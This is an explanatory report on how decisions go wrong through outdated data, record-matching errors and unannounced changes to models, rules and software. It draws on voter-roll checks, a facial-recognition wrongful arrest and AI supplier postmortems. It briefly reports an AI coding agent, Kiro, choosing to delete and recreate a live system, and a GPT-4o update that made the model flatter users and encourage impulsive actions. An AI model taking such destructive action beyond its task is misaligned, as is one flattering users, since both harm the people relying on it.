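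DHS does not cancel registrations, as Broderick and Sauer point out. Its agreements with the states require further checks before a state acts on a result, according to ProPublica. But the court found that letters and cancellations were a predictable effect of telling a state that someone might not be a citizen. Some citizens who belonged to the League of Women Voters, the civic group that brought the case, had lost their registrations this way.

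The list also identified some non-citizens, as its defenders wanted. Polk County in Florida confirmed 69 and removed them from its roll, Putterman reported. The county could not say how many citizens SAVE had flagged, so SAVE's error rate there is unknown.

### From the June ruling to the midterms

On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the expansion of SAVE was unlawful and set it aside. She relied on privacy law, the Social Security Act and the lack of proper notice, and did not decide a separate claim about the records' accuracy. In July a court in Florida ordered DHS to restore some features for four states under an earlier settlement. PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court lifted Sooknanan's restrictions on 25 September while the appeal continued, and that SAVE had scanned at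 least 67 million registrations by then.

Before the November midterm elections, the Maricopa County recorder in Arizona marked 207 voters as "not eligible" because SAVE had flagged them, so they would not get postal ballots. The county attorney investigated 60 of them and found that at least 52 were citizens, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). The county restored some of them only after the state attorney general sued.

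The Justice Department collected state voter rolls so that it could run them through SAVE itself. Sooknanan struck down that project in October, according to Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judge Finally Invalidates DOJ's Nationwide Voter Roll Crusade*, and the department appealed. Federal officials also sent California a list of 20,000 "likely" non-citizens on its roll. *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that 42% of the names were not on the current roll. Either an old copy of the roll or bad matching would produce this result. Some of the birth dates that Santa Cruz County received were in the future, such as 2044, which out-of-date data does not explain.

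On 2 November another judge, Tanya Chutkan, temporarily barred the federal government from sending states such lists, partly because the data might be unreliable (The Straits Times' *Judge blocks Trump administration from pressuring states over non-citizen voting*). The Justice Department then dropped its attempt to stop California from counting the disputed ballots, and an appeals court approved the dismissal in late November (The News International's *US appeals court ends legal fight over 20,000 California election ballots*). The hearings a judge had planned on the accuracy of the California list will no longer take place.

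### Expiry dates

The ageing formula can be used to set an expiry date. If users will tolerate a chance p that an entry is outdated, it should expire at age −ln(1 − p)/r. With r at 0.2 per year and a tolerance of 5%, an address in the storm case expires about 94 days after someone last confirmed it. The age has to be counted from that confirmation, because counting from the date a system copied the entry would let every new copy postpone the expiry.

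Deciding what to do with an expired entry is harder. Deleting a home from the list could leave a patient who uses a breathing machine at the back of the queue, so it is safer to keep the home on the list and ring the household. In SAVE, a code showing that someone is not a citizen should change to "unknown" when it expires, while a code showing citizenship hardly needs to expire, because people rarely lose citizenship.

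Sauer describes SAVE as a service that sometimes cannot confirm citizenship, which is already close to "unknown". Missouri restricted the flagged voters anyway. Commanders at Minab also reportedly went ahead despite alerts that records were old. An expiry date therefore probably does little without a rule for what to do once data expires, and enough time to follow it.

### Checking again before acting

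Rechecking flagged voters would have caught many of the SAVE errors, and the evidence was often easy to get. The Texas Department of Public Safety requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting a driver's licence. Potter County asked the department about nine flagged voters and quickly learned that three had proof on file. The state had not made this check before sending out the lists, but it later asked the department to check all 2,724 names.

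The new check needs a source that has more recent information or proves something that does not change. Jane Nelson, then the Texas secretary of state, warned that some driver's licence records also had the wrong citizenship status. A copy of a naturalisation certificate is better evidence than another status code because it does not go out of date.

Asking the voter by letter is a less reliable check than it seems, because someone who doesn't reply may be a non-citizen but may also have moved, overlooked the letter or lack the documents. Human Rights Watch cites a Brennan Center survey in which more than 9% of respondents did not have proof of citizenship readily available. If an office treats the lack of a reply as confirmation that the voter is a non-citizen, it can cancel a valid registration without any new evidence.

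States also differ in whether officials wait for a voter's reply before changing their status. Mississippi law makes officials mark a voter inactive when they mail the query, so even a voter who answers promptly is inactive for a while. Some may learn of it only at the polling place, where they have to cast a provisional ballot. Delaware, Maryland, Oklahoma and Rhode Island generally give voters time to respond first. After Mississippi added address data from the credit agency Experian, its inactive list grew from 171,000 at the 2024 election to more than 230,000 before the 2026 midterms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi saw a spike in 'inactive' voters for the midterms* (2026). Some of these voters had presumably moved, so the increase doesn't measure the number of errors.

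### Sending corrections to everyone

Corrections have to follow the same path as the original record and reach everyone who acted on it. In Missouri, they went from USCIS to the state and then to the counties, which had to restore the voters' status. About two months passed between the November lists and the January revision. The state's election integrity director had asked USCIS why a person it listed as a non-citizen in October appeared as a citizen in a newer search, so at least one discrepancy was found because Missouri searched again.

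In April 2026 Nelson asked USCIS to tell her office whenever it confirmed the citizenship of someone it had previously identified as a non-citizen. By July the office had received no reply, The Texas Tribune reported. The flagged names may also reach recipients the state does not know of. Broderick said that when SAVE flags voters as non-citizens, DHS also receives their names for possible criminal investigation. Correcting a county's list does not by itself clear a name at DHS.

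Adding a correction is not enough if the old version stays in use. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HoH*, a set of questions about facts that had changed over time, which language models answered using documents retrieved by a search system. Outdated documents made the answers less accurate, and could mislead the models even when the current information was also available. The experiment did not involve decisions passing between organisations, but it suggests that an organisation using such a system should withdraw or clearly mark the old document when it adds the new one.

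## How does a decision attach to the wrong person, place or account?

An identity error attaches a record, permission or action to the wrong person, place, object or account. It can happen even when the data is current. If the power company in the storm example phoned every household on its list that morning to confirm the addresses, a crew could still drive to the wrong one of two streets that share a name.

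A false merge puts two people into one record. For example, a matching program may treat a father and son with the same name as one patient. If a clerk closes that record when the father dies, the son's breathing machine disappears from the list. A split leaves one person with several records. A patient who has changed clinics may have one record that shows the machine and another that shows the right address, and neither alone would send a crew to the right home. Even when every record is correct, an action can go through under the wrong account or permission, for instance if a temporary worker uses a dispatcher's login to approve a ranking.

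Records often don't show whether they belong to the same person. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) reproduces two entries from North Carolina's voter roll, each for a 31-year-old woman, with the same name and recorded birthplace but different addresses. They may belong to one voter who moved or to two different people.

A number unique to each person would show which records belong together, but organisations often have no such number in common. Election offices, for example, seldom had the immigration numbers SAVE needed. Names that should be unique are sometimes duplicated, and two waypoints with the same name triggered a failure in UK air traffic control. Requiring every field to match exactly avoids most false merges but creates more splits. Georgia's "exact match" law required voter registrations to match driver or Social Security records exactly, so a typing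 error or a different spelling could put a registration on hold.

### How matching programs weigh the evidence

Most statistical matching follows a method that Fellegi and Sunter published in 1969. *Theory for Record Linkage* gave a mathematical basis to earlier work by Newcombe and colleagues, who had used a computer to link births in British Columbia to the parents' marriage records. Newcombe's program handled ten records a minute and found about 98.3% of the true matches, while about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

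The program compares two records field by field and needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Typing errors, house moves and changes of name all lower it. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Justice, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Two unrelated people have the same recorded sex about half the time, so agreement on sex is weak evidence. In a population whose ages span about 30 years, only about one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people share a date of birth.

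When a field agrees, it adds a weight of log2(m/u) to the pair's score. When it disagrees, it adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide* gives the same two formulas for matching patients in the state's immunisation registry. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong together. Agreement on a rare surname adds more than agreement on a common one, because strangers are less likely to share it. A missing field adds nothing.

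The program then compares the total with two thresholds. It links pairs above the upper one, keeps pairs below the lower one apart, and leaves the pairs in between for people to review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen limits on false links and missed matches, this rule sends the fewest pairs to review. They wanted few pairs reviewed because manual work is expensive, and wrote that a process that leaves too many pairs undecided is of doubtful use.

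### One pair of records and two answers

Suppose the health authority's list includes Thomas Reed of Mill Lane, who uses a breathing machine. The power company has a customer with the same name and street but a different date of birth. He may be the patient with a mistyped birth date, or the patient's son, who lives a few doors away. The probabilities below are invented.

| Field | m | u | Result | Weight |
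|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | Agrees | +7.57 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | Agrees | +6.49 |
| Street | 0.80 | 0.001 | Agrees | +9.64 |
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.0001 | Differs | −5.64 |
| Total | | | | +18.06 |

A total weight of 18.06 multiplies the odds of a match by about 270,000, but the probability of a match also depends on the starting odds. If the power company has 100,000 customers and exactly one of them is the patient, the odds for any given customer start at 1 to 99,999, a weight of −16.61. Adding the two weights gives 1.45, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, so the probability that the two Thomas Reeds are the same man is 73%.

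Whether 73% is enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If F is the harm from a false link and M the harm from a missed match, linking has the lower expected harm when the probability of a match is above F/(F + M). Tepping proposed choosing links this way in 1968. Suppose the power company thinks leaving out a patient is nine times as bad as ringing the wrong household, so it links records when the probability is above 10%. Suppose the health authority, which also shares medical files, thinks mixing up two patients' files is 99 times as bad as keeping one patient's files apart, so it requires 99%.

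The power company then treats the two Thomas Reeds as one man, and the health authority treats them as two. Both have good reasons for their thresholds, and a common threshold would serve at least one of them badly. But it is dangerous for one organisation to pass on its links without the scores. If the power company returns a list that shows only that the two records are linked, the health authority may assume that the link met the health authority's 99% standard.

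The calculation also assumes that chance agreements are independent, so that two different people who live on the same street are no more likely than anyone else to share a surname. This assumption fails for families. If one in 20 pairs of different people on the same street share a surname, instead of one in 200, the probability that the two Thomas Reeds are the same person falls from 73% to 21%. Binette and Steorts cite work by Xu and colleagues in which allowing for such dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well. So a simple matching program probably most needs human review when it compares relatives with few recorded details.

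The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes the method in everyday use. The department's Splink program links people's records across courts, prisons and probation, and estimates its probabilities from the records themselves. In an Essex pilot, Splink finds the police numbers of people on probation, and the department sends those numbers to the police each day to learn of any arrests. A false link could make a stranger's arrest look like the arrest of someone on probation.

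Most of this matching is automatic, though staff can separate records that Splink has joined and stop it from rejoining them. The department can't count the errors with certainty because the people who label sample pairs by hand can't always tell whether two records match, and their labels vary from person to person. Splink also groups linked records into clusters, so one false link could join the whole histories of two people.

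### Ten lookalikes in ten million

The probability that two records belong to the same person depends on how many records the program searches, as well as how closely the two agree. A larger file has more people whose details match the patient's by chance. If the power company had 10 million customers instead of 100,000, the same four comparisons would give a probability of under 3% that the two Thomas Reeds were one man.

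Facial recognition has the same problem. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers' faces once in a million comparisons. At a passport desk, where it compares one traveller with one photograph, the risk is small. If police search 10 million faces for someone in a photograph, they should expect about ten false matches. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99.99%.

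If the person the police want is in the database and the program finds them, about one candidate in 11 is right. If that person isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, but the results may look the same. Showing only the highest-scoring candidate shortens the list, but that candidate can still be a stranger. A stricter threshold removes more strangers but also more true matches.

Some police forces search far more than 10 million faces. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* reports that Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition, has a database of billions of photographs taken from the internet. At one false match per million, a search would produce about a thousand false candidates for every billion photographs. That rate is an illustration, not a measurement of Clearview's program, but it shows how low the error rate has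 to be before police can rely on a single name from a search of that size.

The similarity score beside a candidate measures how alike two images are, not how likely they are to show the same person, so a high score doesn't settle whether the match is right. Two civil-liberties groups made this point to a federal court in Nevada, in the case of a man whom police arrested after a casino's system matched him to someone the casino had banned. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the casino's security director put false alerts at around 10%, while a former guard put them at closer to 50%. The guard also described false matches with scores of 100%, some between people who looked nothing alike. Even the lower estimate means about one alert in ten is wrong, far more than a guard might expect from a score of 100%.

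### From a lead to an arrest in Fargo

In April and May 2025 someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran the photograph from the fake card in their case through Clearview's facial recognition software. It returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away. West Fargo passed the result to Fargo's police. A judge signed a warrant on 1 July, and officers arrested Lipps on the 14th. She was in jail until 24 December, the day after the police, prosecutors and a judge agreed to drop the charges. Bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

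Each force seems to have relied on the other for part of the checking. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, described his detectives' mistake at a news conference in March 2026. According to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*, they wrongly assumed that West Fargo had submitted the surveillance photographs along with the photograph on the card. They also assumed the card was the same one the suspect had used in Fargo on 9 May. KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) instead reports that detectives believed the surveillance photographs had gone to a state intelligence centre. In both versions, they wrongly thought someone had searched for the face of the woman at the bank.

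West Fargo police passed on what they regarded as intelligence. Their chief, Pete Nielsen, said in WDAY Radio's *West Fargo Police Chief clarifies involvement in Lipps case* that the software had found "a potential suspect with similar features". His force did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in its own case, and he said any charges in the Fargo case were solely for Fargo to handle. Nielsen did not say that West Fargo expected Fargo to verify the match, but his account strongly implies it.

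To connect Lipps with the Fargo theft, detectives had to establish that the face on the card was hers, that the card was part of the crime, and that the woman who carried it was the woman pictured on it. The software provided evidence only for the first of these. A forged card can show someone other than the person carrying it. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that, according to Lipps's lawsuit, she differed from the woman on the surveillance video in build, facial features and tattoos.

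Lipps's lawyer said in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* that an officer had looked at her social media and decided she was a close enough match. This check added little, because the search had found her through a social media photograph. Someone a program picks from billions of images for looking like the suspect will probably look like the suspect to an officer too. Records of where Lipps had been would have been independent evidence, but her lawyers say they have seen no sign that officers looked for any before seeking the warrant.

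In its reply to the lawsuit, Fargo denies that the detective failed to investigate further or presented the match as a positive identification, and says investigators used other methods alongside facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city also acknowledged that it had had no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training in it. Sottile could not establish what other evidence had tied Lipps to the crimes. Zibolski's admission about the photographs is the firmest evidence of what went wrong, since it came from the head of the force that made the mistake.

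The false match explains only part of Lipps's time in jail. She spent more than three months of it in Tennessee, where she also faced alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. She first appeared in a North Dakota court on 31 October, but Fargo's detective did not learn until 5 December that she was in custody there. Zibolski said the county had no easy way to tell his department when someone was in jail on one of its warrants. But Lipps's lawyers have seen a 14 July email notifying North Dakota officers of her arrest. Prosecutors told the detective about the defence's evidence on 12 December, and the case ended 11 days later.

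Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), adopted in March, treats a match only as a lead and forbids an arrest based on the match alone. Officers should submit every image from an incident and must record which agency ran the search. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, the officer and a supervisor must review whether independent evidence supports the match. Submitting every image addresses the mistaken assumption in the Lipps case, and recording the agency lets anyone who later reads the file ask that agency what it searched.

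The policy also bars officers from using other police forces' systems. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, Zibolski said he and his senior staff had not known that West Fargo had one, while West Fargo says Fargo had made "numerous requests" to use it. Both accounts may be true if detectives made the requests without telling their superiors. The ban gives Fargo more control over how searches are run, but a search by the state centre can also return a lookalike.

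Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that by 2 December Fargo had asked the federal court to dismiss the case.

### Acting with someone else's permissions

A computer system usually checks which account sent a request (authentication) and what that account may do (authorisation). Neither check shows who or what is using the account. A software agent using an engineer's account can therefore do anything the engineer can, and the log may show only the engineer's name. In the storm case, an agent that a dispatcher has asked to correct one address might also be able to approve the whole ranking.

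In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* retells this account, which four people gave to the Financial Times. They said AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the person operating them, with the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

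Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer in one region, a service that shows customers what they spend, and that no customer got in touch about it. Amazon also told the press that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

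Amazon's explanation largely fits the newspaper's, since both describe an agent with more authority than the task needed. Excessive permissions explain how Kiro could make the deletion, but not why it did. An engineer with the same permissions might have tried a less drastic repair first, though nothing published shows what one would have done. After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Such a review would have helped whether a person or an agent had proposed the deletion, which fits Amazon's view that the problem was wider than AI. The change also suggests that one engineer's permissions were not the only weakness.

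Several employees also told the Financial Times that another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it also told reporters that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. The Kiro case is therefore much better documented.

Standards for agents' identities are still at an early stage. In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, it covers how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can act with little human supervision, and proposes a project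 to adapt existing methods of managing accounts and access. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST now summarises them in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where it also says it will publish resources and take comments as the work proceeds, without a fixed deadline.

An organisation can already give each agent its own account, with only the permissions its task needs, and log which agent acted and for whom. The power company's agent could then change addresses but not approve rankings, and any attempt to approve one would fail and appear in the log. These limits would not stop the agent from changing the address of the wrong Thomas Reed, because it would have permission to edit both records.

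## What happens when a model, rule or program changes and its users do not know?

The storm decision can still go wrong with the right address and account if the ranking changed last week. It depends on a model, the threshold that turns the model's scores into action, the surrounding software, the dispatchers' procedure, the contracts and the law. If the firm also uses a language model to read clinic notes, the decision also depends on that model's prompt (its standing instructions) and any documents it retrieves.

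For each of these, the version that applies to a decision is the one in force when somebody made it. Different people change them on different days. If all eight change once a year, people make the decision under nine combinations of versions that year, and testing one combination gives direct evidence only about that one.

### A threshold that outlived its model

Suppose the power company tested version 4 of the firm's model in March and wrote into its procedure that every home scoring above 80 gets a crew before dark. In a storm that cuts off 400 homes, version 4 would score 40 of them above 80. In November the firm installs version 5, which ranks the homes in the same order but gives lower scores, so only 12 of those 40 score above 80 and the other 28 households wait until morning.

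If the firm had judged version 5 by its AUC, it would have seen nothing wrong, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The power company had approved a threshold of 80 for use with version 4. Nobody withdrew that approval, so it carried over to version 5, although nobody had tested that version with a threshold of 80.

Tursio, which makes a search program for businesses, had a milder version of this problem. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company's prompts worked reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4-32k. When Tursio ran the same prompts with newer models, 98% of its tests passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Tursio found the failures in development because it had a large set of tests. A company without such tests would probably have heard about the failures from customers.

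### When the law changed and the program did not

In Australia, a program that did not use machine learning kept cancelling unemployment payments under a rule that Parliament had changed. Job seekers have to do things such as attend appointments and apply for jobs. Until April 2022, if an official decided that someone had persistently failed to do so without a reasonable excuse, the law said the official "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament changed "must" to "may", so officials then also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate.

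The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that neither the program nor the officials' practice changed when the rules changed in April 2022. An official still recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and the computer then cancelled the payment. That entry had been enough to decide the matter under the old rules, but it covered only one of the two questions under the new ones.

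The program cancelled the payments of 964 people in this way before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused such cancellations in July 2024. Nobody knows how many of them would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had planned no changes because the amendments were supposed to reflect existing practice. Its policy staff had also thought that its lawyers understood how the automation worked.

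iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* quotes the Ombudsman on the delay. Outside lawyers raised the error in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else, and DEWR took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. In DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the department plans to remove automated decisions during 2026 where the law requires it.

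### Faults behind an unchanged name

An organisation that rents a model over the internet usually knows it by a name, such as Claude Sonnet 4. The supplier can change the servers and code that run the model without changing that name. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes problems that such changes caused in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic misrouted about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how it distributed requests among servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had much worse service than others. On Amazon's cloud platform, the share never rose above 0.18%. Two organisations using the same model in the same week could therefore get very different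 results.

A separate fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. Another surfaced after engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 because the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word. In late August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, but it had also been hiding a different bug.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

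OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began reversing it on 28 April because the model had become too eager to please. It would, for example, validate users' doubts or encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept the model's eagerness to please in check.

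The update did well in automated tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes gave few details.

The trained model can also stay the same while the product around it changes. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes in the tool:

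- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium so that users would wait less. It explained this in the tool and showed people how to change the setting, but most kept the default. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that, after an hour's idleness, deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to the prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later included one with a 3% drop. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

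Developers who accessed the same models directly rather than through these products were not affected. A log of only the model's name would not have shown any of the three changes.

These accounts come from the suppliers, which know most about what happened but choose what to publish. They describe worse answers, mostly in chat and programming, and none links those answers to a harmful decision in another organisation. They are good evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, but they do not show how often such changes harm anyone.

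### Better on average and worse on some cases

Even an announced update that improves a model's average score can break cases that used to work. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often this happens with three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model the same 900 public test questions, changing only the model's name in the requests. They repeated every question 50 times because the same model can answer correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

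| Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

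Xu and Wu also compared GPT-5.4 directly with Sol. On every test where the average score rose, the answers to between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions became reliably worse. When they shuffled the labels showing which model had given each answer, their method found almost no changes, so these declines are not random noise. They deliberately chose tests on which the models still made mistakes, so the rates are probably lower for routine work.

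Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions, but the gap shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring tolerated small differences in layout, so most of the drop came from formatting. A person might not have noticed these differences, but a program that expects an exact layout could reject or misread the answers.

It would help users to know which answers an update will break. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs of "negative flips", answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. They tested measures such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's, but none worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss in detail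 had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. All their models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

Going back to the old version for everything also introduces errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one of the prompts, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 broke 6.7% of judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of those the newer model had got right. If an update raises the number of correct answers, reversing it will break more answers than the update did, because more answers are right only under the new version than only under the old one.

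### Pinning and updating

Pinning means keeping one version and refusing automatic updates. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends it where suppliers allow it, along with new tests after any update, even a minor one. With pinning, users keep running the version that was tested and approved until they decide to change it.

A pinned model also keeps its faults. If version 4 ranks younger patients too low, it will do so in every storm until someone replaces it. Customers can pin only what the supplier allows, and Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected requests for models that customers had named. The law can also change while a program stays the same. The Australian program was in effect pinned for more than two years after Parliament had changed the rule.

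Suppliers retire old models as well, and a rented model stops working on its shutdown date. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied open-source programs whose developers replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. That figure overstates how many programs broke, because among the late replacements that reviewers confirmed as genuine, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure and 40% were repairs to working products.

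In about 8% of genuine replacements, the code hid the failure by catching the error and returning something else, such as an empty result. One program that identified breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If the power company's software showed the previous ranking when a model was missing, the dispatchers could easily mistake it for a new one.

Kim argues that longer notice would help. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and 89% of replacements of its models came late. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, only 13% of replacements were late. But leaving that service meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan. For an OpenAI model with six months' notice, 97% of replacements were late. The case for longer notice therefore depends heavily on one event, the end of the Assistants API. Pinning a dated version of a model seems to be a minor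 cause of trouble, since reviewers agreed that it was the cause in only 6 of 118 replacements.

Pinning a version still seems the better default for decisions that can seriously hurt someone, provided somebody knows when that version will be retired and tests its replacement well before then. Automatic updates make more sense for security fixes, because waiting leaves a known weakness open.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a way to test model updates. The organisation that uses the model writes down what it needs, groups its test cases by the kind of harm a failure would do, and blocks an update if it fails in any group. Their trial used only 25 prompts, with three to five runs of each. Code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign of a silent change to the model, but with so few runs it could have been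 chance.

Testing each group separately stops a good average from hiding a bad result, but each group's sample has to be large enough. If an update causes errors in a share q of a group's cases, a random sample of n cases from that group has a 1 − (1 − q)^n chance of including at least one of them. To have a 95% chance of catching an update that causes errors for 5% of homes with breathing machines, the power company needs to test 59 such homes. If the update causes errors for only 1%, it needs to test 299. A general sample of 1,000 homes might include only 20 with breathing machines, which would give a 64% chance of catching the 5% fault.

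### Which version did the reviewer approve?

In 2025 a healthy man in his twenties in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the likely cause to a summary that Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, had written in the man's medical record. The man had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain and probable heart disease, listed type 2 diabetes with doses of medication, and named a "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

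Matthew Noble, speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), said that a member of staff had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version". He also said that a person has to review every document before filing it. If both statements are true, a log entry with the reviewer's name and the time would be accurate but misleading, because it would suggest that somebody had checked the diabetes diagnosis and agreed with it. If the system had kept Annie's draft beside the filed text, a comparison would have shown that the two were the same.

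Noble called the case a one-off human error. An NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The man and a nurse found the mistake at a blood test. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, has since found that patients are often the ones who notice errors by AI scribes, related tools that write consultation notes.

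### What to write down

A decision record is a stored account of the inputs, governing versions, output and human action behind one decision. It should give:

- the inputs, with the times that show their age;
- an identifier for every version in use, including thresholds and procedures;
- the output itself;
- what the reviewer saw and did;
- the authority for the decision, such as the section of a law or procedure.

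The inputs need version numbers too, since a source may send a corrected copy, as Missouri did with its SAVE lists. The record has to include the output because it may not be reproducible. A language model may answer differently the next time, or the supplier may have retired it. Xu and Wu kept the full answers from their experiment, along with the request settings, the times and the model identifier returned with each answer, so other researchers can check the scoring without running the models again.

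Here is a record for one home in the storm, under the new model and the old threshold.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Thomas Reed, 12 Mill Lane: no crew before dark. 14 November, 16:42 |
| Inputs and times | Medical list of 1 November; address last confirmed on 20 October of the previous year. Outage map of 16:30 |
| Versions | Ranking model 5, in use since 10 November. Threshold 80, approved in March with model 4. Dispatch software 7.3. Storm procedure, edition 6. Data contract, June amendment. State emergency law, as amended in July |
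| Output | Score 74, position 25 of 400 |
| What the reviewer saw | The first 20 homes with their scores, without the dates of confirmation |
| What the reviewer did | M. Shah, on Shah's own account, approved all 400 homes after 50 seconds, opened no record and changed nothing |
| Authority | Storm procedure, edition 6, section 4, which lets the duty dispatcher approve the ranking |

An investigator who had only the log entry "approved by M. Shah, 16:42" would know whom to question, but Shah might not know which model was running. The entry would not show whether a score of 74 came from version 4 or version 5, or whether Reed's home was on the screen. With the full record, an investigator can see that the threshold is older than the model. If the firm has kept version 4, it can run the same inputs through that version to find out whether Reed would have had a crew before dark.

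The software has to record the versions at the moment of the decision, because someone who fills them in later from an installation plan will record what should have been running, which may not be what was running. Even a record made on time depends on what suppliers disclose. The name "Sonnet 4" would not have shown a customer that a request had gone to the wrong server, although an exact time would have helped Anthropic look for it. The record also contains medical details, so the power company has to limit who can read it while still giving access to the people who investigate mistakes.

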